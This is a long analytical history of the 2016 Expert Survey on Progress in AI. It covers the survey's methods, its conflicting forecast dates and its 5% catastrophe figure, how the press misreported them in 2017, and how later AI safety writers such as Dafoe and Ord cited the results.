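# The influence of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI on forecasting, strategy and policy

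## The 2016 survey and the numbers that were cited

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The questions were mainly about when machines would outperform people at every task and what good or harm would follow. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies forecasts about AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who held posts at Oxford and Yale. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results as a preprint and became one of the most discussed papers of its year. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the journal version, *Viewpoint*, in July 2018. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, and the series is called ESPAI.

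Later writers mostly cited a handful of numbers from the 2016 survey. Each number comes with conditions that are easily lost in a short quotation, and two of the most quoted dates are hard to reconcile with each other.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues set out to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 21% replied.

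An earlier poll had a much looser sample. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported 170 replies from about 550 people approached in 2012 and 2013. The two philosophers invited people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines with broad human-like ability), all of which they had organised or hosted. They also invited members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The conference and the AGI meetings supplied 115 of the replies, and the most-cited list supplied 29. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040. The average probability of an "existential catastrophe" was 18% overall but differed considerably between groups, at 24% in the AGI group and 8% among the most cited authors.

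In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI, the main AI association, a single question about when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 replies listed in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni took this to show that few experts considered AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats, whereas Bostrom had. Dafoe was also on the team that had just finished collecting answers for the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

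That survey was better placed to settle the argument because anyone with a paper at either conference qualified, so the researchers did not pick the experts themselves. The invitations also revealed little. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), Grace recalled telling people only that the questions concerned progress in the field, and offering money. Müller and Bostrom's letter had said that the answers would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". In a June 2017 review, the blog Slate Star Codex judged the new sample "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field", unlike one that relied on "weird futurist conferences". (The blog's author disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.) A later survey paper, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), noted other merits: respondents gave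 whole probability distributions, and the team tested whether a question's wording affected the answers.

The advantage was limited, because the response rate was lower than Müller and Bostrom's 31% and the team had ties to Bostrom. Three of its members were affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, and the paper thanks him for inspiring the project. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Neither trait predicted a person's forecast for human-level AI, which makes it less likely that non-response skewed the dates. The comparison is less informative about attitudes to risk, where non-response bias (a difference of opinion between those who answer and those who do not) would matter most. Grace wrote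 that "we don't know" what the non-respondents thought.

### The headline figures

The survey's two most important definitions are those of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. This definition of HLMI sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

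| Question | Result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% chance within 9 years, 50% within 45 | Aggregate forecast |
| FAOL | 10% chance within 20 years, 50% within 122 | Aggregate forecast |
| HLMI, 50% chance, by region of undergraduate study | Asia 30 years, North America 74 | Aggregate forecast for each group |
| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Extremely good 20%, good 25%, neutral 20%, bad 10%, extremely bad 5% | Median probability for each outcome |
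| Priority of research on reducing AI risk | 48% want more, 12% want less | Share of respondents |

All the periods run from 2016, so the two 50% dates are 2061 and 2138. Slate Star Codex, writing in 2017, counted from that year and gave 2062 and 2139. The paper's abstract rounds 122 years to 120.

The regional figures group respondents by where they took their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere to study or work. A 44-year gap between groups with similar professional training suggests that something other than technical knowledge influenced the forecasts, but Grace and colleagues did not establish what.

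The phrase "aggregate forecast" needs some unpacking. Each respondent supplied three points. Half of them named the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance; the other half received fixed dates and supplied the probabilities. To each person's three points Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves whose cumulative form starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. They then averaged the curves year by year. With N respondents, the aggregate probability for year t is

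F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the "50% date" is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Suppose there were only two respondents, one giving HLMI a 90% chance by 2061 and the other 10%. The aggregate forecast would be 50% by 2061, a view that neither of them holds. So the 45-year figure does not mean that half the researchers expected HLMI by then, nor that the typical researcher named that year. Both the choice of curve and the choice of average later drew reanalysis.

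A plain median gives a slightly different date. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported that people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Both questions are about points on the same curve, so the difference is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the wording alone. The paper averages over the two.

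### The 5% figure and the 48%

The outcome question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. This figure is a probability, not a share of respondents, and half of them gave 5% or more. It is conditional on HLMI arriving and has no deadline. Extinction was also only an example of an extremely bad outcome. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods written years later, Grace concedes that it is not entirely clear which catastrophes respondents had in mind. The question therefore does not support describing the result as "a 5% chance of human extinction".

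Part of the gap between the survey's 5% and Müller and Bostrom's 18% comes from comparing a median with a mean, so the gap alone doesn't show that the mainstream was far less worried. A few very high answers can raise a mean but have little effect on a median. When AI Impacts put the same question to a larger group in 2023, the median was again 5% while the mean was 9%. Medians of separate answers also need not add up to 100%, and the five in the paper add up to 80%. Slate Star Codex's list gives 40% for the neutral outcome where the paper's table has 20%, which brings the list's total to 100%.

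Grace thought any group of scientists who gave a 5% chance of something near extinction from their own project was "worthy of special note", but added that this might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". Such misuse is hard to rule out with the 2016 data, because the survey had no other question about extinction to check the answers against.

The 48% who wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks were answering a broad question. Its examples of such research included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy work, as well as work on long-term existential risk. A narrower set of questions asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal could do serious harm. Some 70% considered this a problem of at least moderate importance.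 But 63% rated it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and about 8% rated it more valuable. Writers could therefore accurately cite the survey as evidence that researchers took the risk seriously or that they felt no urgency about it.

### Forty-five years or 122

The survey's strangest result is the 77-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. If an occupation is a task or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the full results page, makes this point and also gives the plain medians. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 0.01% chance. Even the single occupation of AI researcher was expected to be automated later than HLMI, in 50 years rather than 40.

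Different respondents, randomly chosen from the same population, answered the HLMI and FAOL questions. The gap therefore doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, and it probably comes from the questions themselves. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which found gaps of more than sixty years in every round of the survey, suggests other explanations. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or have forecast when employers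 would adopt the machines rather than when automation would become feasible. The paper says explicitly that the correct explanation is unknown.

Slate Star Codex concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion on this". That seems right about the dates, at least as point estimates. The weaker claim that many researchers did not regard human-level AI within a few decades as absurd still stands. The gap between 2061 and 2138 need not undermine an argument that relies only on this weaker claim, but anyone whose argument depends on 2061 in particular has to explain why they did not use 2138.

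### What a citation can show

With two such different dates to choose from, an author who has already reached a conclusion can usually find a number to support it. This is one reason to be careful about inferring influence from citations, a difficulty also familiar in other fields. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) examined 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales and found that officials mostly cited research to support an argument or a decision. It was often impossible to tell whether the research had helped to produce either. The paper distinguishes instrumental use, where research is applied directly to a problem; conceptual use, where it changes how people understand an issue; and symbolic use, where it justifies a position held for other reasons. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing research impact, adds that symbolic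 use is hard to measure because policy-makers may not admit to it or even notice it.

For the 2016 survey it is more practical to sort the cases by what a later author did with it:

- A number cited as support. The author makes a claim and attaches the 45 years or the 5% to it. If the claim would read the same without the number, the citation is weak evidence of influence.
- A number used as a cross-check. The author reaches an estimate by some other method and compares it with the survey's. The comparison matters only if a mismatch would have led the author to revise the estimate, or at least to trust it less.
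- A number used as an input to a calculation. Here anyone can replace 45 years with 122 and see how far the output moves. That shows whether the result depended on the survey, though not whether anybody acted on the result.
- A questionnaire reused. Later researchers take over the definitions and the wording, and the survey shapes what they measure even if they distrust every answer it received in 2016.

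None of these establishes that a decision changed. That would require evidence of what the decision would otherwise have been, such as an earlier draft, a stated rule for weighing the evidence, or testimony from the people who decided. Citation counts can also understate influence, because they miss documents that draw on research without citing it or that cite only a review summarizing it. Newson and colleagues found documents of both kinds.

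## 2017: how a preprint became one of the year's most discussed papers

Grace's team posted the paper in May 2017 on arXiv, a server where researchers share work before peer review. This was eleven months after the last respondents finished the questionnaire and fourteen months before a journal published the paper. By early June, the international press was covering the survey.

### New Scientist's headline and Musk's reply

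New Scientist headlined its story "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". On 5 June Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to the magazine's tweet. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* quoted his reply: "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040", because "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential".

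News outlets then covered Musk's reply as a story of its own, but reported only the earlier end of his range. Teslarati used "in 2030" in its headline, Futurism titled its article *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030*, and Nature World News (2017) contrasted the experts' 2060 with Musk's 2030.

Musk's objection doesn't really apply to the survey, because the respondents stated their own probabilities rather than extrapolating a date from past progress. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Musk's range lies between those two dates, so the researchers had not ruled it out, but they thought it less likely than he did. The questionnaire did contain an extrapolation exercise, in which, as AI Impacts explains, people estimated how far their subfield had come and how long that had taken, but the 2060 date did not come from that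 exercise.

On 6 June, a blogger at Utrecht University rejected both dates in *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2017), calling it obvious that computers of the current kind would never write good poems, do philosophy or show compassion. Like Musk, the blogger was responding to New Scientist's account, which gave the forecast as a year without a probability.

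### What the press selected

The BBC, Newsweek, MIT Technology Review, the Daily Mail and many others followed. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, an annotated list of 23 pieces, describes most of them as summaries of the findings. They commonly emphasized the gap between Asian and North American forecasts, the 5% figure and the economic effects of widespread automation.

Dates for particular jobs were the easiest results to retell. Business Insider's article, reposted as the World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), told readers not to expect humans to be driving 18-wheelers by 2027 or performing delicate surgery by 2053. It called these the years when AI was "slated to take over". ZDNet's headline had truck drivers "out of jobs by 2027". In the survey, these were the years by which automation had a 50% chance of being feasible,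 whether or not employers had adopted it. Grace and colleagues also asked only a random subset of the 352 researchers about each milestone, sometimes as few as two dozen.

The paper's abstract made some of this simplification easy. It gives "by 2027" for truck driving without a probability. It also says that researchers expect AI to outperform people at many activities "in the next ten years", but gives examples dated 2031, 2049 and 2053. That sentence is still in the abstract of the journal version by Grace and colleagues.

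Journalists could tell opposite stories depending on whether they used the HLMI or the FAOL date. New Scientist used the 45-year forecast for HLMI, while the BBC's *How long will it take for your job to be automated?* (2017) used the 120-year forecast for FAOL and presented it as good news, saying that many people would "probably be safe in our jobs for some time to come". Grace told the BBC that one of the biggest surprises was how late the forecasts were, because she had expected recent progress in machine learning to make them earlier.

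Other outlets presented both dates as two stages of one process. The Daily Mail reported in its headline that AI would outperform humans at all tasks in 45 years and could take every job "in the next century". Teslarati noticed that 120 years was much further off than 2060 and attributed the gap to a "long tail of increasingly smaller tasks". That cannot be right, because HLMI already covers every task, large or small. The gap was probably an effect of wording, but these outlets presented it as a timetable in which AI masters the tasks first and takes the jobs later.

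Some reporters were more careful. ZDNet explained that the survey's Go milestone required AI to beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had not met this condition, because it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's lifetime. By AI Impacts' account, the blog Human Cusp still cited Go as a case where AI had overtaken people much faster than researchers predicted.

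AI Impacts notes that press coverage of the 5% figure "usually described [it] as low". The Daily Mail considered it relatively good news, as did the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma, which added reasons why AI might not be very dangerous. New Scientist found it less alarming than the likely social upheaval. But Axios stressed the risks, and TechRepublic concluded that people should guard against a global catastrophe. The paper gave some basis for the reassuring reading, since it leaves the figure out of the abstract and reports it under a heading that begins by calling positive outcomes likely. New Scientist treated the same figure differently when the 2023 survey produced it again, putting it in the headline as the chance of human extinction.

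### How a 50% chance became a date

The *Media* page of Grace's website lists the headlines of 23 pieces from 2017. Nine of them give a date or a number of years for machines surpassing people at everything or taking every job. Only two, from CTV News and TechRepublic, state the odds. Yahoo and The Register hedge with "may" and "might". The other five, including Newsweek's and New Scientist's, say that it will happen by or in the stated year.

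Articles often gave the odds further down. AI Business opened by saying a survey had "revealed" that AI would beat humans at everything by 2060, and mentioned the 50% chance in its next paragraph. HuffPost did much the same. Someone who read only the headline would have thought that experts expected HLMI by 2060, and would count them wrong if it had not arrived by 2061, even though the aggregate forecast gave that outcome an even chance.

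### What the ranking counted

On 12 December 2017 Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, released its list of the year's 100 most discussed papers, with the survey paper in 16th place. By 15 November the paper had been mentioned in 4,708 tweets, 137 news stories and 24 Facebook posts, according to *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017), a notice from NISO, an American standards body.

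Altmetric reported 18.5 million mentions of 2.2 million research outputs for the year, in an announcement reproduced by Price (2017) in *Rankings*. The company left opinion pieces out of its list; otherwise, an article on climate change by Barack Obama would have come first.

Altmetric's score is a weighted count. Kent Anderson, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), a blog about academic publishing, listed the weights, and applying them to the survey paper's counts gives a rough idea of where its rank came from:

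| Type of mention | Number | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 137 | 8 | 1,096 |
| Tweets | 4,708 | 1 | 4,708 |
| Facebook posts | 24 | 0.25 | 6 |

By this count, tweets supplied about 81% of the points from these three sources. Anderson calculated that Twitter supplied 42% of the score for the Top 100 as a whole, and news 54%. The table leaves out blogs and other sources, and Altmetric's algorithm may adjust the raw counts, but Twitter seems to have contributed a much larger share of the survey paper's score than it did for other papers on the list.

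Musk's tweet may have sent people to the preprint without adding directly to its Altmetric score. He was replying to a tweet about a magazine article, and Altmetric can score coverage separately from the research it covers. One scientist commented under Anderson's post that a Nature news item about one of their papers had almost twice the paper's own score.

Anderson mainly complained that the list rewards famous journals with good press offices, along with prominent authors and institutions. The survey paper came from Oxford and Yale, but no journal had published it in 2017, which makes its rank more surprising. Anderson also asked why a news story should be worth 8 points and not 3 or 15. Someone from Altmetric replied in the comments that the weights were "unquestionably subjective" and that the company relied partly on user feedback about what felt right.

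Discussing the previous year's list in Scientific American's *Pres. Obama Wrote the Year's Most Talked-About Science Paper*, Altmetric's founder, Euan Adie, cautioned that the most shared papers were not necessarily the best, because the score does not separate favourable attention from unfavourable. A hostile news story about the survey therefore raised its score as much as a favourable one.

The preprint made the list before it had passed peer review, although Altmetric wrote in its 2017 announcement that articles had to be "primarily research & peer reviewed". A year later Altmetric described the rule more loosely, as admitting journal articles and preprints intended for publication.

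### Early criticism

MIT Technology Review published one of the few critical pieces in the first wave. As AI Impacts summarizes it, the magazine argued that a forecast of 40 years can be a red flag, because the forecaster will be retired by roughly then and nobody will be able to hold them to the prediction. AI Impacts answered that it had found no evidence for this theory.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* examines the claim that people predict exciting technologies for the last years of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters should expect a shorter wait. But in a dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. In the 2016 survey, which offers a more direct test, seniority did not predict a respondent's HLMI forecast, even though senior researchers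 have less of their careers left.

That counts against the retirement theory, but people of any age might say "40 years" because it sounds distant without sounding impossible. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, examined this possibility in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He compared the milestone dates from the 2016 survey with those from the 2022 survey and found that the median date had become three years later. It would have become six years later if forecasters always named the same distance, and would not have changed if they had a fixed date in mind and no new information. Most of the milestones are short-term, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the HLMI date.

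Alexander's original review, published on Slate Star Codex in June 2017, had focused on inconsistencies in the answers. He pointed out that several respondents were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20% chance by 2100. He wrote that the experts' statements contradicted each other "and quite often themselves". Alexander wondered what job could remain after AI research, which respondents expected to be the last of the listed jobs to be automated, in about 80 years, when they expected the automation of all jobs about 40 years later.

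In his review, Alexander nevertheless found a use for the survey. He had often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, and the survey refuted this. The refutation holds even if the answers are unreliable, since it only requires that some researchers saw such a chance.

Alexander also estimated how many respondents should have been worried. On Alexander's figures, half gave at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years, about 40% thought an "intelligence explosion" (runaway improvement once AI does the research) more likely than not, and 70% accepted Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals. Multiplying these shares gives about 14% who held all three views, yet only 5% placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field. Alexander admitted that the multiplication assumes the three views are unrelated. The first share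 is also wrong. The 10% chance within nine years comes from the aggregate forecast, which a minority with very early dates can pull up. In AI Impacts' plain medians, respondents asked for a year put the 10% point 15 years away, and those asked for a probability gave 1% within ten years, so fewer than half of the respondents held the first view. Alexander had called the averages "deceptive" earlier in the same review.

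Other readers objected that the paper presented the experts as credible when its own data gave reasons to doubt them. In the closing discussion, Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should think AI experts can foresee progress, and acknowledged a long-term study in which political experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. They then gave reasons for optimism about expert forecasts. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, and so have some trends in AI performance, which experts could use in their predictions. Averaging many people's predictions also tends to be more accurate than relying on one person picked at random.

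Neither argument applies well to this survey. Regular trends help only forecasters who use them, and nothing in the paper indicates that the respondents did. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but a question's wording biases everyone who reads it in the same direction. The gap between 45 and 122 years would probably remain with ten times as many respondents. The same problem affects a comparison that Grace and colleagues offered as reassurance. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, had surveyed a broader group of AI and robotics experts in 2017 and obtained median dates of 2061 and 2065, close to the 2057 median that Grace and colleagues found. Because Walsh had asked an almost identical question, the agreement suggests that the choice of experts mattered little but doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

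More than half of the respondents who were asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. The forecasts varied so widely that many of these respondents must have been wrong. This result appeared only on AI Impacts' website, though readers deciding how far to trust the group would have wanted to know it.

The team did not hide the inconsistency. They called the FAOL question "logically similar", reported that its answers were much later, and acknowledged in the supplement that framing effects appeared in every prediction question. A fair criticism is that the abstract gives the two dates in one sentence without indicating that they conflict. Grace was later blunter than most critics had been. In the 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, she listed inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses and saw "little reason to think these forecasts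 are highly reliable".

### From attention to authority

The ranking continued to be cited after the news coverage ended. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, hosts a page on the paper by Grace and colleagues that gives the Altmetric rank and lists the outlets that covered the survey. The list includes MIT Technology Review but doesn't mention that its article was critical. Grace's own website lists "Altmetric 16th most discussed paper in the world 2017" under "Honors", beside her places on Time's list of influential people in AI and Vox's Future Perfect 50. Unlike those two lists, which editors chose, the Altmetric rank came from a count of mentions. The 2025 FAQ also cites the ranking, but only to show that the survey had drawn enough attention for misunderstandings to spread, and its case for the survey's method doesn't rely on it.

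These pages show how the survey's own team and a centre that promotes its work chose to present the survey. Neither claims there that the forecasts are accurate because many people discussed them. The pages are poor evidence that the ranking made outsiders trust the survey more. Its other sources of authority probably did more to earn their trust.

University names were the most visible source of prestige in the 2017 coverage. HuffPost credited the study to Yale and Oxford. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) put "according to Oxford University" in its headline, although the university had made no forecast. The much less famous AI Impacts and MIRI appeared in the BBC's account but not in these headlines. The BBC also added to the study's prestige by naming Yann LeCun of Facebook, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Zoubin Ghahramani of Uber as "among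 those they contacted". Responses were confidential, so readers could not tell whether any of the three had taken part.

The number of respondents, 352, was a better reason for trust, and nearly every article quoted it. The sample was large enough to show that unease about AI was not confined to a few eccentrics, but its size didn't help readers decide which of two conflicting dates to believe.

Peer review came too late to explain the attention the paper received in 2017. In the FAQ, Grace argues that because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 survey, the method of its near-identical successors has "essentially been peer reviewed". That is a reasonable answer to people who call the method too weak for a journal. Referees could judge the sampling and the wording of the questions, but they could not check a forecast for 2061.

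The paper also drew attention because there were few alternatives. Müller and Bostrom's poll predated AlphaGo and much of the progress in deep learning. Alexander begins his review by saying that he had been waiting for a new survey for a while. Walsh's survey covered dates for human-level AI, but writers had almost no other source on how likely machine learning researchers thought a catastrophe was.

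## 2017 to 2022: the survey in AI safety strategy

People who wanted more money and talent to go into AI safety had been making their case for years without a figure for how likely machine learning researchers thought a catastrophe was. Such a figure was clearly useful to them, but their advocacy came first, which matters for judging what the survey changed.

### The case before the survey

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* came out in April 2016, weeks before researchers began answering the survey. The charity, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, argued that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence this century, and that work on the risks received well under $10 million a year in funding.

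In 2017 Robert Wiblin wrote a much fuller profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. He quotes Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of the 29 most-cited authors who replied gave human-level machines better than even odds by 2050 and more than a 10% chance by 2024. He doesn't mention the 2016 survey, perhaps because he finished before the preprint came out (he still treats that year's spending on AI safety as a forecast). He gives 1–10% as the charity's own estimate of the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years.

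Funders also took an early interest. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a report on AI as a cause for donors, relied on Müller and Bostrom for its dates too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, became one of the field's main funders. Grace and colleagues acknowledge support for the 2016 survey from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy was already interested enough in AI to support the survey, so the results can hardly explain why it became interested.

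### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, who had helped to run the survey, used its results in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research programme on the politics and institutions of advanced AI that he first drafted in July 2017, two months after the survey's preprint. In the introduction, he writes that AI experts see about a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two, on a scale comparable to the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. In a footnote, he attributes both numbers to the survey's median respondent and explains that they refer to AI that is better than all humans at all tasks.

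The ten-year number matches the aggregate forecast, but the median respondent gave as little as 1% in AI Impacts' plain medians. Dafoe therefore overstates the typical respondent's ten-year estimate by as much as a factor of ten. He also applies answers about HLMI to a broader class of transformative AI, but this doesn't weaken his argument. Machines that outdo everyone at everything would surely transform the world, so transformative AI must be at least as likely as HLMI.

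Dafoe cautions against relying heavily on these forecasts. In the same footnote, he warns that nobody knows whether the respondents are calibrated (whether things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time), and that they are not experts in forecasting or in the broad course of AI. He adds that "other more careful approaches" give a similar timeline, so by his own account he could have reached a similar estimate without the survey. Later he notes that many surveys have put such questions to "untrained and uncalibrated experts", and he asks for better ways to elicit and combine expert judgment.

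Dafoe uses the outcome question differently, "as evidence of the importance of this field", meaning AI safety. He writes that most respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and at least a 15% chance of one that was "on balance bad" or worse. The 5% is right, but the 15% equals the sum of the medians for the two bad outcomes, 10% and 5%, and the median of the combined chance can differ from that sum. For example, if one respondent gave 10% to "bad" and nothing to "extremely bad", another gave nothing to "bad" and 5% to "extremely bad", and a third gave 30% to each, the medians would be 10% and 5%, but only one of the three would put the combined chance at 15% or more. Dafoe had the raw data and may have calculated the figure properly, but it can't be derived from the published table. The table is also hard to reconcile with his remark that most respondents thought a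 beneficial outcome very likely, since the medians for the two good outcomes were only 20% and 25%.

The agenda's case for the importance of the field hardly depends on these numbers. Dafoe describes four routes to catastrophe and argues for each without the survey: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong values, and competition that gradually wears away what people care about. The survey adds some assurance that people who build AI don't find the general worry absurd.

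### Ord's *The Precipice*

The survey has a larger role in *The Precipice* (2020), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's future. Ord uses it once for predicted dates and once for opinions about risk.

He gives the dates before arguing about what could go wrong. He correctly reports the aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025, then tells readers to interpret it with care. He thinks it reflects what experts find plausible more than when AGI will arrive, and he notes that the experts disagreed a great deal. He concludes that the expert community on average considers AGI "plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century". His argument then asks what would happen if people built AGI, so it depends on the chance of AGI being high enough to worry about, not on a particular year.

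Ord returns to the survey to answer Oren Etzioni, who had called the case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, "very much a fringe argument". Ord first names prominent people who disagree with Etzioni, including Stuart Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg. He then calls the survey perhaps "the best window" into what AI researchers believe. He cites its findings that 70% of respondents accepted Russell's argument, 48% wanted society to give safety research more priority, and half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. He finds the last result remarkable, and wonders in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would say this about the field's goal.

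Most of Ord's account is accurate, and he states the 5% figure more carefully than almost anyone in the 2017 press did. But he describes the sample generously when he calls the respondents "top" and "leading" researchers. Anyone with a paper at either conference qualified, and the median career length was six years. He is also imprecise about the 70%, who said that Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, which isn't quite the same as agreeing with it. Of those 70 percentage points, 31 came from people who called the problem only "moderately" important.

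More seriously, Ord's main text leaves out the 63% who thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Ord says the substantive disagreement is over whether a threat that looks decades away should concern us now. The omitted result is the survey's closest evidence on that question, and it counts against his position. He could fairly reply that respondents were comparing the problem with others in their own field, and that many more wanted society to do more about safety than wanted it to do less. Still, a reader who saw only the 70% and the 48% would think researchers felt more urgency than they did.

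Without the survey, Ord could have shown that some eminent researchers were worried, but not how common the worry was. Grace had pointed out in June 2017 that a collection of quotations can show that many big names are concerned without showing how many big names there are in total or which opinions are never published.

Ord's version also reached some readers through the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, which reproduces thirteen pages of the chapter, without the endnotes, as an introduction for newcomers and recommends printing them out. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* is less faithful to the survey, which it describes as covering 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". In fact, 1,634 was the number of people contacted, and the 5% was a probability, not the share of experts who predicted that outcome. The blog's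 predecessor, Slate Star Codex, had listed the outcomes as probabilities in its 2017 review. The mistake makes the survey useless as an answer to Etzioni, because a view held by only 5% of a field is a fringe view.

A count of citations can easily miss these uses. AI Impacts (2016) keeps a list of places that cite its work, which it describes as non-exhaustive and last updated in 2024. Of the 23 entries for the 2016 survey, 18 date from 2017 and are mostly news coverage. The list includes neither Dafoe nor Ord. Their citations are also weak evidence that the survey persuaded outsiders, because the people involved belonged to a small circle. Dafoe had co-written the survey, and his agenda thanks Grace, Evans, Zhang and Ord for their help.

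### From 5% to a priority

Arguments that go further than Ord's reply to Etzioni usually have this shape:

1. Many machine learning researchers give at least a 5% chance that HLMI will turn out extremely badly.
2. A 5% chance of human extinction justifies large precautions.
3. Therefore work on AI safety deserves priority.

As written, the argument's first line gives an opinion about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, but its second line treats that opinion as the actual chance of extinction. The argument also needs some reason to think that the work would help.

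The opening claim about researchers is true, but the median gives little information about the spread of opinion. The median would still be 5% whether everyone in the upper half had answered 6% or 90%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 50%, so few of them expected a catastrophe. Anyone estimating an expected loss, however, needs the mean, which was 14% in the 2022 survey.

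It is hard to tell how much thought respondents put into their answers. The whole questionnaire took about 12 minutes. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they had thought about when HLMI would be developed, 39% chose "a lot" or "a great deal" and 33% chose "a little" or "very little". The paper gives no matching figure for how much they had thought about the consequences of HLMI. Some respondents also attributed other people's fears to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 74 who described the most important misunderstandings, 11 named the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them.

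One objection is that the question was conditional on HLMI existing, so a respondent who considered HLMI practically impossible could give it a 5% chance of ending in disaster and not worry at all. But there can't have been enough such respondents to explain the result, because the median person asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years.

When Dafoe and Ord were writing, reading "extremely bad" as extinction was a guess, and both avoided it by keeping the questionnaire's wording. That reading now looks more reasonable, because questions AI Impacts added in 2022 about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment drew median answers of 5% and 10%. But Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who answered a later round and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specified no mechanism.

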